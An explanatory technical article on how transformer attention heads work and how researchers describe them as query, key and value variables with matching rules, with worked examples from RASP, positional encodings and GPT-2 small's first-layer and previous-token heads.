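# Attention heads described by the variables and rules they implement

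## How attention heads and feed-forward layers work

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. At each point in a text, a head gives weights to the points it can read from and copies information from them to the current point. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with eight heads in each attention layer. Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and transform the information at each point separately.

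Training shapes a head by adjusting four matrices of numbers. In the base model of 2017, each matrix has 512 × 64 entries, so one head has about 131,000 numbers, none of which means anything by itself. A description of what the head computes, in words or a few lines of code, might be "at every position, find the token one step back and copy its identity here". Such a description can turn out false, because it implies where the head will put its weight on new text and what it will add there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares finding these descriptions to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

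### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 items. The same word can be cut differently depending on where it appears. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Each token's place in the sequence is called its position. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a matrix $W_E$ with one row per vocabulary item.

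Every position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix, and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one number per vocabulary item (a logit), and the logits give the probabilities for the next token. Because each output is added to the stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding. It therefore makes sense to ask what one head contributes.

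Only attention heads move information from one position to another. Without them, the best a model can do is estimate which token usually follows the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The individual coordinates of the stream are poor candidates for meaning. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 to stand for anything in particular, and a description of a head has to find its terms elsewhere. (Real models also rescale the vector before each layer reads it. Analysts usually fold this step into the neighbouring matrices, and the equations below leave it out, along with constant bias terms.)

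### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a row vector, at the moment the head reads it. The head multiplies it by three matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. They are short vectors, of length $d_h$ (64 in the original model, 256 in Google's Gemma 7B). To find out how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ by a dot product. The result is the attention score:

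$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_h$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores that large would leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Then the head takes the weighted sum of the values, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to the width of the residual stream:

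$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Both sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not see that token, so position $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The table of weights $a_{ij}$ for one input is the head's attention pattern.

Suppose the current position can read from three positions, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Softmax first takes the exponential of each score, giving $e^2 \approx 7.39$, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head writes mostly the first value, with some of the other two mixed in.

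Scores of 12, 10 and 10 would give the same weights as 2, 0 and 0, since only the differences count. A gap of 5 instead of 2 would raise the first weight to about 0.99. The weight also depends on the number of other positions, so a score of 2 against a hundred zeros gets only about 0.07. Because every weight is above zero and the weights sum to one, a head always attends to something. A rule in words, such as "attend to the previous token", describes a sharp choice that a head only approximates, and the approximation is better when the gaps between scores are larger.

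### Where to look and what to copy

The query and the key never appear in the result except through their dot product, and the value never appears except multiplied by $W_O$. Substituting the definitions into the equations shows this:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first product, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the QK circuit and the second, $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there and in what form. They also note that the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs, although programmers usually implement them as a single large multiplication for speed.

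Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why the QK and OV circuits can be studied separately. They run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. One part of this function comes from the current token's embedding, which reaches the unembedding without passing through any head, and the rest comes from the OV circuits. If two later positions put the same weight on the same earlier token, that token has the same effect on both.

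In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, one can multiply a head's QK and OV circuits out to the vocabulary and read off which pairs of earlier and current tokens promote which next token. For example, a head might help to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit lets "keep" promote "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the current token, so the same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in their models. These errors are good evidence that the two circuits describe something real about the computation, because a free-form table of three-token phrases would not have them.

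Reading the circuits is still laborious. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one multiplied-out matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Above the first layer, $x_i$ also contains the output of earlier heads, so the OV circuit of one head can change what the QK circuit of a later head compares. The split into QK and OV circuits is exact for a single head given its input, but describing what a deep head does in terms of the original text also requires tracing that input back through the earlier layers.

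### The feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer takes the residual stream at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x_i) = g(x_i W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u g(x_i \cdot w_{\text{in},u})\; w_{\text{out},u}$$

The right-hand form describes the layer one neuron at a time. Neuron $u$ has an input vector $w_{\text{in},u}$ (a column of the first matrix) and an output vector $w_{\text{out},u}$ (a row of the second). In the original transformer, $g$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the dot product of the stream and the input vector is 3, the neuron adds three times its output vector to the stream. If it is −3, the neuron adds nothing. Each neuron therefore looks like a conditional rule that adds a certain vector when the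 stream contains a certain pattern.

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same matrices at every position. It can respond to a combination of two tokens only if some head has already moved information about one of them to the position of the other. The layer's nonlinearity also prevents multiplying out the whole computation, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness of their work. But the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the layer's coordinates are not arbitrary, and a single neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream.

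### How position enters the score

As the equations stand, a score depends only on the contents of the two vectors, so the model needs another way to represent position. The older solution is the absolute position embedding, a vector for each position that the model adds to the token's embedding before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sine and cosine waves, with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10{,}000 \cdot 2\pi$ positions. They got nearly identical results with vectors learned in training, which GPT-3 also uses. Since the embedding is now a sum $e_i + p_i$ of a token part and a position part, the score of a first-layer head expands into four terms, any of which the head can rely on: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position.

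Rotary position embedding (RoPE), from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, adds nothing to the residual stream. Instead, each head cuts its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. Where a query and a key sit at positions $i$ and $j$, the two rotations partly cancel, and only the difference survives:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_m q_i^{(m)}\, R\big((j-i)\,\theta_m\big)\, k_j^{(m)\top}$$

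Here $R(\alpha)$ is a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, and $\theta_m$ is the speed of pair $m$. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest turns by roughly a ten-thousandth of that in the standard setting. In the fastest pair, positions 7 and 5 differ by two radians, and so do positions 107 and 105. EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* explains that shifting the query and key by the same amount leaves the angle between them unchanged. The values do not rotate, so RoPE affects which positions a head attends to but does not change the OV circuit. The QK circuit becomes a family of matrices, one for each distance between query and key. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes RoPE as the predominant method, and both Llama 3 and Gemma use it.

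One of Su and colleagues' arguments for RoPE was that it makes attention scores fade with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, doubt that this is the main benefit. The fading appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, which is rare in practice. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its largest attention weight at exactly that distance. So one can tell whether a head in a RoPE model prefers nearby tokens only by examining what its matrices do.

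### Features, ablation and replacement

If single coordinates of the residual stream mean little, a rule about a head has to be stated in other terms, usually features. Ferrando and colleagues define a feature as the basic unit of information in a model's activations, representing a property of the input that a person can recognise. In practice, researchers look for features as directions in activation space. There seem to be far more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. A calculation by Elhage and colleagues makes this plausible. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their output.

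To separate such overlapping directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, on a model's recorded activations. For each activation $x$, it computes a long list of feature strengths, $f = \text{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b)$, and approximates $x$ as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises reconstruction errors and having many strengths above zero, so only a few features are active for any one activation. One feature might, for example, be active almost only on tokens inside quotation marks. The reconstruction is never perfect, so any rule stated in terms of these features leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

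A description of a head also needs to be tested, and most tests intervene on the running model. Ablation removes a component and measures what changes. For example, researchers might set one head's output to zero and check whether the model can still continue a repeated phrase. Activation replacement (also called "activation patching") replaces the component's activations with others. Researchers might record a head's output on one sentence, insert it while the model processes another, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two methods this way, though many researchers also use "ablation" for replacing a head's output with its average. Holding attention patterns fixed, as in the thought experiment above, is also a form of replacement.

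In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) of an English–Russian translation model. The model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. But they kept training the encoder while they removed heads, so the remaining heads could have learned to do the work of the others. The result therefore shows how few heads the task needs, but it doesn't measure how much the intact model relied on the 38 that were removed.

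### From patterns to rules

The first transformer paper noted that different heads appear to perform different tasks, and early studies named heads by their attention patterns. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position, in practice the next or previous token, at least 90% of the time. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy at finding the word in a given grammatical relation was at least 10% higher than that of a guess based on typical word order. Another head, in the first layer, attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

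Names of this kind summarise where the weights fell on some sample of text, but not what the head responds to. In one of the English–Russian models, the best head for getting from a noun to its adjective picked the right word 74% of the time, while always choosing the most common relative position would have scored 72%. The pattern alone doesn't show whether this head responds to adjectives or to the adjacent word. For getting from a verb to its direct object, the best head scored 78%, against 41% for the most common position. A fixed distance cannot explain that result, but it remains unclear which property of the verb the head compares with which property of the object. Later researchers look for the rule that produces the pattern, and for what the head copies from its target, which an attention pattern does not record.

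## Query variables, key variables and matching rules

An attention head can be described by three variables and a matching rule. The query variable is the property that the head reads at the current position. The key variable is the property it reads at each position it could attend to. The matching rule determines which pairs of query and key values make the head attend. The value variable is the property that the head copies from the positions it attends to. For a head that copies the preceding token, the query and key variables are both position, the matching rule is "key position = query position − 1", and the value variable is token identity.

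A variable takes one value at each position of each text, from a set fixed in advance. In GPT-2, token identity has 50,257 possible values and position has 1,024. Some variables are available only after earlier layers compute them. For example, the previous token becomes available at a position once a head has copied it there. The presence of a learned feature can also be a variable. The query variable, key variable and matching rule describe a head's QK circuit. The value variable describes its OV circuit, so two heads can share a matching rule and still copy different things.

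### Select and aggregate

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) first stated matching rules formally. It introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The `select` operation takes a list of keys, a list of queries and a comparison, and returns a table of true and false entries with one row per query and one column per key. The `aggregate` operation takes that table and a list of values and, for each row, averages the values whose entries are true.

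With the keys 0, 1, 2, the queries 1, 2, 3 and the comparison "key < query", `select` matches query 1 with key 0, query 2 with keys 0 and 1, and query 3 with all three keys. If the corresponding values are 10, 20 and 30, `aggregate` averages the selected values for each query and returns 10, 15 and 20. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from RASP programs to transformer weights, treats one `select` together with one `aggregate` as the rough counterpart of an attention head.

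The comparison is the matching rule, which programmers call a predicate. If both variables have finitely many values, one can write it as a matrix $M$ with a row for each query value and a column for each key value, and a 1 wherever the two match. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers whose heads have to take this form. Let $u_i$ be a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the query value at position $i$, and let $w_j$ do the same for the key value at position $j$. Then the selection table for a text is

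$$S_{ij} = u_i\, M\, w_j^{\top}$$

This has the same form as the attention score $x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}$, with $M$ in place of the QK circuit. $M$ and $S$ are both tables of zeros and ones, but $M$ has an entry for each pair of values and stays the same for every text, while $S$ has an entry for each pair of positions and changes with the text, as an attention pattern does.

### Three rules on the sequence "c a b a"

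Number the positions of "c a b a" from 1 to 4, and suppose that three heads all copy token identity but follow different rules. At the last token they do the following:

| Rule | Query variable | Key variable | Position picked | Token copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous position | position | position | 3 | b |
| Closest earlier key with the same token | token | token | 2 | a |
| First position | none needed | position | 1 | c |

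The three matrices, with positions 1 to 4 or the tokens a, b, c in order along both sides, are

$$M_{\text{prev}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_{\text{same}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_{\text{first}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All rows of $M_{\text{first}}$ are equal, so the query makes no difference to it.

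The previous-position head and the same-token head make identical selections on the sequence "a a a". Both select position 1 from position 2 and position 2 from position 3, because the closest earlier "a" is always one step back. Neither has a match at position 1. Their selections are also identical on any other text made of one repeated token, but they differ on "c a b a". An attention pattern is therefore evidence for a rule only on texts where the competing rules make different selections. The same problem arises in natural text with the English–Russian head that finds adjectives.

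### Several matches, or none

$M_{\text{same}}$ does not fully determine where the head attends from the last token of "c a b a", because positions 2 and 4 both hold an "a". The words "closest earlier" add two conditions that the matrix does not contain. The head must exclude the current position and choose the nearest remaining match.

*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) defines an attention operation with a matching rule, a value, a default for when nothing matches, a mask that can exclude the current position, and a tie-breaking direction, leftmost or rightmost. In "closest earlier", "earlier" means masking the current and later positions, and "closest" means taking the rightmost match. If the same-token head took the leftmost match instead, it would pick position 1 from the third "a" of "a a a", just as the first-position head does.

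Other formal languages handle these cases differently. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a symbolic machine built around queries, keys and values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language whose programs compile to transformer weights.

| | Several keys match | No key matches |
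|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | average of the matching values | default value, such as 0 |
| Friedman and colleagues | closest match | first token |
| Smolensky and colleagues | leftmost match, or optionally rightmost | no change |
| Shaw and colleagues | average for numbers, undefined for categories | undefined |
| *Unique Hard Attention* | leftmost or rightmost match | default value |

A trained head with softmax splits its weight between equal scores. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) distinguishes softmax from two idealisations of it: average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, and unique-hard attention, which gives all of it to one of them. A softmax head also has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing matches. A rule for a real head must therefore specify where the weight goes when there is no match, which may be the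 case for most of the text.

The same attention pattern can also be described with different variables. In ALTA, a head can test only whether the key equals the query or belongs to a set of values held by the query. Shaw and colleagues still get a previous-position head, because their example program stores two variables at each position, its own index and the index of its left neighbour. The head uses the neighbour's index as its query variable and each position's own index as its key variable, and matches them by equality. They point out that the feed-forward layer before a head can prepare whatever variables the head needs, so the restriction matters little. A description that uses position for both variables, with the rule that the key is one less than the query, picks the same positions in every text, except at the first position, which has no left neighbour. But the ALTA version implies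 that the residual stream contains a separate record of the neighbour's index, which researchers can look for in a trained model.

### The four parts of a first-layer score

With absolute position embeddings, the input to a first-layer head is $x_i = e_i + p_i$. The head's score, with $W$ for the QK circuit, is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\underbrace{e_i W e_j^{\top}}_{\text{token–token}} + \underbrace{e_i W p_j^{\top}}_{\text{token–position}} + \underbrace{p_i W e_j^{\top}}_{\text{position–token}} + \underbrace{p_i W p_j^{\top}}_{\text{position–position}}\Big)$$

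where the query comes first in each name. Each part is a table over a different pair of variables:

- **Token–token** carries the same-token rule, and any other rule about which token goes with which.
- **Position–position** carries the previous-position rule, if its largest entries lie one step off the diagonal.
- **Token–position** lets the current token determine where to look. For example, every full stop could attend to position 1.
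- **Position–token** lets the current position determine which token to look for, such as a line break from position 900 onwards.

The first-position rule needs no query variable, so either part with position as its key variable can implement it by giving position 1 a high score for every query. The rule "closest earlier key with the same token" needs both the token–token part to find the matches and the position–position part to choose the closest.

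The two mixed parts seem to do little in practice. In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) plotted all four parts for BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions, and found that the mixed parts looked nearly uniform. They then trained a variant without the mixed parts, with separate matrices for tokens and positions. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 82.96 for their BERT baseline. The variant also treated the marker at the start of each input differently, so dropping the mixed parts may not account for the whole gain, but heads can evidently work without them.

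The split covers only the first layer, because in later layers the outputs of earlier layers add more terms. It also requires a position embedding $p_i$, which models with RoPE do not have.

### Heads 1 and 7 of GPT-2 small

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied detokenization, the process by which early layers put words back together after the tokenizer has split them. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, they calculated the score of each of the 12 first-layer heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from the weights, without running the model on any text.

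Their version of the score has six parts, because GPT-2 has two complications that the formula above leaves out. One is a constant bias vector $b$, which the model adds to every query. It contributes a bias–token part and a bias–position part, which depend on the key alone. (The bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it disappears in the softmax.) The other is layer normalisation, which divides each input by its standard deviation $\sigma$ before the head reads it:

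$$s_{ij} \propto \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,W_K^{\top}(e_j + p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

Heads 1 and 7 have very different token–token parts. Head 1's table, plotted for a random sample of tokens, has a clear diagonal line, showing that a token gets its highest score with a copy of itself. Its scores run from −47 to 127. Head 7's table has no diagonal, and its scores run from −35 to 31. When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens in the 50,257-token vocabulary are " sap" and "Al", which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". When the current token is "yo", "Tok" scores highest. For " chloride", the high-scoring tokens include " copper", " vinyl" and " sodium".

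Kamoda and colleagues selected these examples because they make sense, so they also scored every head systematically. For each possible current token, they ranked every vocabulary item by its token–token score. They then compared this ranking with bigram counts, which are how often each item comes directly before the current token in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They measured the agreement with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 1 if every token that precedes the current one in the text outranks every token that doesn't, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the counts.

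| | Average over current tokens | Current token "iens" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 7 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Head 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Head 7 had the highest average of the twelve, followed by head 11 with 0.81 and head 6 with 0.79. The average for head 1 means that common predecessors score somewhat lower there than other tokens. The scores came from the weights, and the corpus was used only to check them. The test measures only the order of the scores, so a head could rank every pair correctly and still spread its attention over many tokens if the gaps between the scores were small.

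For both heads, the bias–position part rises steadily with position, and since a head cannot attend beyond the current position, the nearest tokens score highest. The position–position part adds a wave that also peaks near the current position. On real text, with the current token at position 500, head 7 attended mostly to the last few tokens, much as the position parts alone would predict. Head 7's rule is thus roughly "a nearby token that often comes before this one". The head's bias–token part also favours rare tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between score and frequency.

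Head 1 mostly attended to position 500 itself, although its position parts predict a different pattern. This happened because every token matches itself, and in head 1 the token–token part outweighs the rest. The head fits the rule "same token, current position included". On "c a b a", such a head would put much of its weight on position 4, though someone who had seen only the diagonal in the token–token table might have expected it to look back to position 2.

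As a further check, Kamoda and colleagues removed each of the six parts from the score in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. As in BERT, the two mixed parts mattered less than the others.

### Rules, labels, summaries and subspaces

A matching rule is more specific than several similarly named descriptions of heads. For example, the pattern label "previous-token head" also fits the same-token head on the input "a a a", even though that head follows a different rule.

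A natural-language summary of a head can be true without specifying what the head does for most combinations of query value and key value. "Head 7 joins pieces of words" fits the pair " sap" and "iens", but when the current token is " Jackson", head 7 also gives high scores to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael", which are whole words. Someone who knew only the summary would probably have ruled them out. The token–token table gives the score of every pair. A sentence in plain English can also be a rule if it covers every combination of query value and key value, as "the token one step back" does.

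A variable's subspace is the set of directions in the residual stream that the model uses to store it. In the networks of Smolensky and colleagues, each variable has its own block of coordinates, with one coordinate for each possible value. They also describe a version that uses the same rules but spreads every variable over all the coordinates. Conversely, a researcher might find the directions that a head's query matrix reads without knowing whether they hold position, token identity or something else. Finding the subspace often helps researchers find the rule, but they must still identify the values and which of them match.

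### Graded scores

Real attention scores are graded and add up, while a rule gives only a yes or no for each pair. Weiss and colleagues made this simplification knowingly. A RASP selection stands for a pattern in which the selected pairs have similar, high scores and all others have strongly negative ones. For one of their tasks, checking nested brackets of two kinds, they had to add an operation that selects the best match instead of every match, which softmax allows but a yes-or-no table does not.

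A yes-or-no matching rule can describe a head correctly on one text and fail on another. Suppose a hypothetical head's token–token part gives 10 to identical tokens and 0 to all others, and its position–position part subtracts 1 for each step back and 20 for the current position. At the last token of "c a b a", positions 1 to 4 score −3, 8, −1 and −10, so over 99.9% of the weight goes to position 2, which fits the rule "closest earlier key with the same token". In a longer text where the only earlier match is 12 steps back, that match scores −2 and the token just before the query scores −1. The token just before the query then gets about half the weight and the match gets less than a fifth, so the rule fails.

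A description can keep the named variables and let the table contain real numbers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this in a dialect of RASP, writing a first-layer head as four selectors, one for each part of the score. Each selector has its own real-valued matrix over tokens or positions, and the head adds the four results before the softmax. The invented head fits this form without loss, because its two tables predict both the short text and the long one. A 0/1 rule is the special case in which the entries fall into two well-separated groups.

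Some matching rules depend on graded scores. In a small model that Huang and colleagues trained to sort numbers, one head has a matrix whose entries are largest where the key is slightly greater than the query and fall off as the key grows. Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9 and the current number 9, a yes-or-no rule "key greater than query" would select both 10 and 15 and mix them. The graded matrix gives 10 a higher score than 15, and 10 is the next number in sorted order.

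*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) proves that graded scores can also be translated back into yes-or-no terms for heads that give all their weight to a single highest-scoring position. On a finite vocabulary, such a head can produce only finitely many scores, so a program can write each binary digit of the score as a true-or-false expression. It then checks, for each possible score, whether that score is the maximum, and fetches the value from the position that has it. But the bound on the number of possible scores roughly squares with every layer, and the proof doesn't cover the mixing of values that softmax produces.

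Graded tables are hard to avoid. A perfect 0/1 table for "same token" in GPT-2 would have 50,257 linearly independent rows, but queries and keys in GPT-2 small have only 64 entries, so a head's token–token table can have at most 64. A head can still give every token its highest score with itself. For example, if each token's query and key were the same vector, and these vectors lay at different points on a circle centred on the origin, each token would have a larger dot product with itself than with any other token, but its neighbours on the circle would score nearly as high.

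A real-valued table over named variables is still a rule table, and every first-layer head has one. Whether the table is a useful description depends on how briefly it can be stated. For head 1, "same token" captures the most prominent feature of the token–token table. Head 7's table seems to have no such short form, because nothing general about " sap" and "iens" makes them a pair, except that they often appear together in English text.

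## How a previous-token head finds the previous position

A previous-token head attends mainly to the position just before the current one. Its matching rule is "key position = query position − 1", and the head usually copies the identity of the token at that position. The first position has no match and can attend only to itself, so all its attention weight stays there.

A head scores positions only by the dot product of a query and a key, so it cannot directly subtract one from a position. Instead, its weights must produce queries and keys that give the previous position the highest score. How they can do this depends on how the model represents position.

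### Turning a circle back one step

Suppose that a model's position embeddings lie on a circle, each an angle $\theta$ further round than the one before. A head can then use a QK circuit that turns every point back by one step and lengthens it by a factor $\beta$:

$$p_i = (\cos i\theta,\ \sin i\theta), \qquad W = \beta \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad p_i W = \beta\, p_{i-1}$$

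The score is the dot product of the turned vector with $p_j$ (here $\beta$ already includes the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$):

$$s_{ij} = \beta \cos\big((i-j-1)\,\theta\big)$$

The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is largest when $j = i-1$. With $\theta = 36°$ and $\beta = 20$, position 10 gives a score of 20 to position 9 and about 16.2 to positions 8 and 10. Positions 1 and 7 score 6.2, and the rest score below zero. After the softmax, position 9 gets about 96% of the weight, and positions 8 and 10 get about 2% each. With $\beta = 10$, position 9 would get only 77%.

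The circle closes after ten positions, so position 11 has the same embedding as position 1. At position 12, the head therefore gives positions 11 and 1 equal weight, 48% each. Rotating by a smaller angle per position avoids the repetition but puts the points closer together. With all of GPT-2's 1,024 positions on a single circle, $\beta$ would have to be about 200,000 to keep 96% of the weight on the previous position.

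With several circles that turn at different speeds, the head can use a much smaller $\beta$. Suppose it adds the score from a second circle, which closes after seven positions and also has $\beta = 20$. The position 11 steps back gets 20 from the first circle but −18 from the second. Together the circles repeat only every 70 positions. Within that span, apart from the previous position, the positions 22 and 50 steps back get the most weight, each about 2% of what the previous position gets. The sine and cosine embeddings of Vaswani and colleagues are a set of such circles, so a single matrix can turn them all back one step.

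### One layer without a position encoding

In a model without any position encoding, a first-layer head cannot follow the rule. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a text made of a start marker followed by the same token twice. The last two positions hold identical vectors, so their keys are identical and the head must give them equal attention. The previous position therefore gets less than half of the attention, whatever the model's parameters are. More generally, reordering the earlier tokens does not change the head's output at the current position.

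Liu's January 2026 blog post *Sparse attention 2* examined what such a head learns instead. The model had only a token embedding, one attention layer and an unembedding, and it had to output the second-to-last token of a sequence. It succeeded on sequences of two tokens, although Liu had expected it to fail. The token embeddings had spread out around a circle, and the QK circuit had become roughly −200 times the identity matrix. On a circle, a token has its largest dot product with itself, so the minus sign gives the current token the lowest score. The attention weight therefore goes to the only other position, the previous one.

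With longer sequences, the head can still avoid the current token but cannot distinguish between the others. For sequences of $C$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, Liu estimates the best possible perplexity at $V(C-2)/(C-1)$, and the training runs matched this estimate. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.) The estimate is probably too high for larger models. With enough embedding dimensions, a model could identify all $C-1$ candidates from the average, but not which came last, so it could give each an equal probability, for a perplexity of about $C-1$.

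Liu, in *Sparse attention 4*, then added learned position embeddings and trained the model on sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of 30. It now learned the task reasonably well. The embedding of position 3, the target, had moved to one side along the direction $s = (1, 1)$, and those of positions 1, 2 and 4 had moved to the other side. The QK circuit was

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.41 & 1.35 \\ 0.19 & -2.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s\,W s^{\top} \approx -1.1$$

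The negative result means that a position gives higher scores to positions on the opposite side, so position 4 attends to position 3.

This head has not learned a general rule for finding the previous position. The task covers only the last of four positions, where the previous position is always position 3. From position 2, the head could not single out position 1 along $s$, because positions 1 and 2 lie on the same side. The solution was also only approximate, and it got worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer sequence.

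A deeper model can recover position even without position embeddings, because the mask hides later tokens. Position $i$ can attend to exactly $i$ positions, so a head that attends evenly to all of them gives the start marker a weight of $1/i$. A later layer can use this weight to identify the position, but the differences are small at later positions. Between positions 499 and 500, the weight changes by only 0.000004. Barbero and colleagues mention an earlier proof that transformers can recover absolute position through the mask, but they consider it of limited practical value because it relies on the universal approximation theorem, which allows feed-forward layers of any size.

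Models without a position encoding learn language fairly well. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma from scratch on Wikipedia, and the perplexity was 4.86 without a position encoding and 4.46 with RoPE. These figures don't show whether the model without one developed previous-token heads.

### Recency in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small's learned position embeddings form a helix, a circle with a steady drift added, in their three main directions. The model's sharpest previous-token head is L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4, both counted from zero). It does not depend on the fine detail that a head could in principle use to find the previous position by turning the helix back one step. If each group of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged embedding, L4H11's attention pattern and the model's predictions stay nearly the same.

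Some earlier heads, such as L2H2, attend to the previous position less exactly. Their scores rise steadily towards later positions but drop for any token that matches the current one, much as in Liu's model with two positions. The mask removes everything after the current position, and the drop lowers the current position's score, so the previous position has the highest score.

A head separates neighbouring positions better where its score is rising than where it peaks. If positions lie on a circle and the score peaks at position $i-1$, a position one step away scores only about $\beta\theta^2/2$ lower. If the score instead peaks a quarter turn ahead of the current position, each step back lowers the score by about $\beta\theta$, as long as the distance back stays well below a quarter turn. With $\theta = 0.01$ radians, this makes the score difference between neighbouring positions 200 times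 as large.

The method fails on doubled tokens because the previous token's score also drops when it equals the current token. The rule for L2H2 is therefore closer to "the most recent position with a different token", which adds token identity as a query and key variable. This rule and the previous-position rule select the same positions in text without doubled tokens.

L4H11 has a peak at the previous position instead of a dip at the current one. Its pattern breaks down when every fifth position is blocked from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, and it also has difficulty with doubled tokens. So at least some of its position variables are ones that earlier heads computed and wrote to the residual stream, somewhat like the stored index of the left neighbour in the ALTA program.

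A head's positional kernel is how it spreads attention based on position alone. For a first-layer head, this is the attention pattern it would have if every token were the same. In GPT-2 small, none of the twelve first-layer heads has a kernel that focuses sharply on the previous token. The kernels of heads 3, 4 and 7 concentrate on roughly the last five tokens, those of heads 5 and 11 are almost even over the whole text, and the other seven fade slowly with distance.

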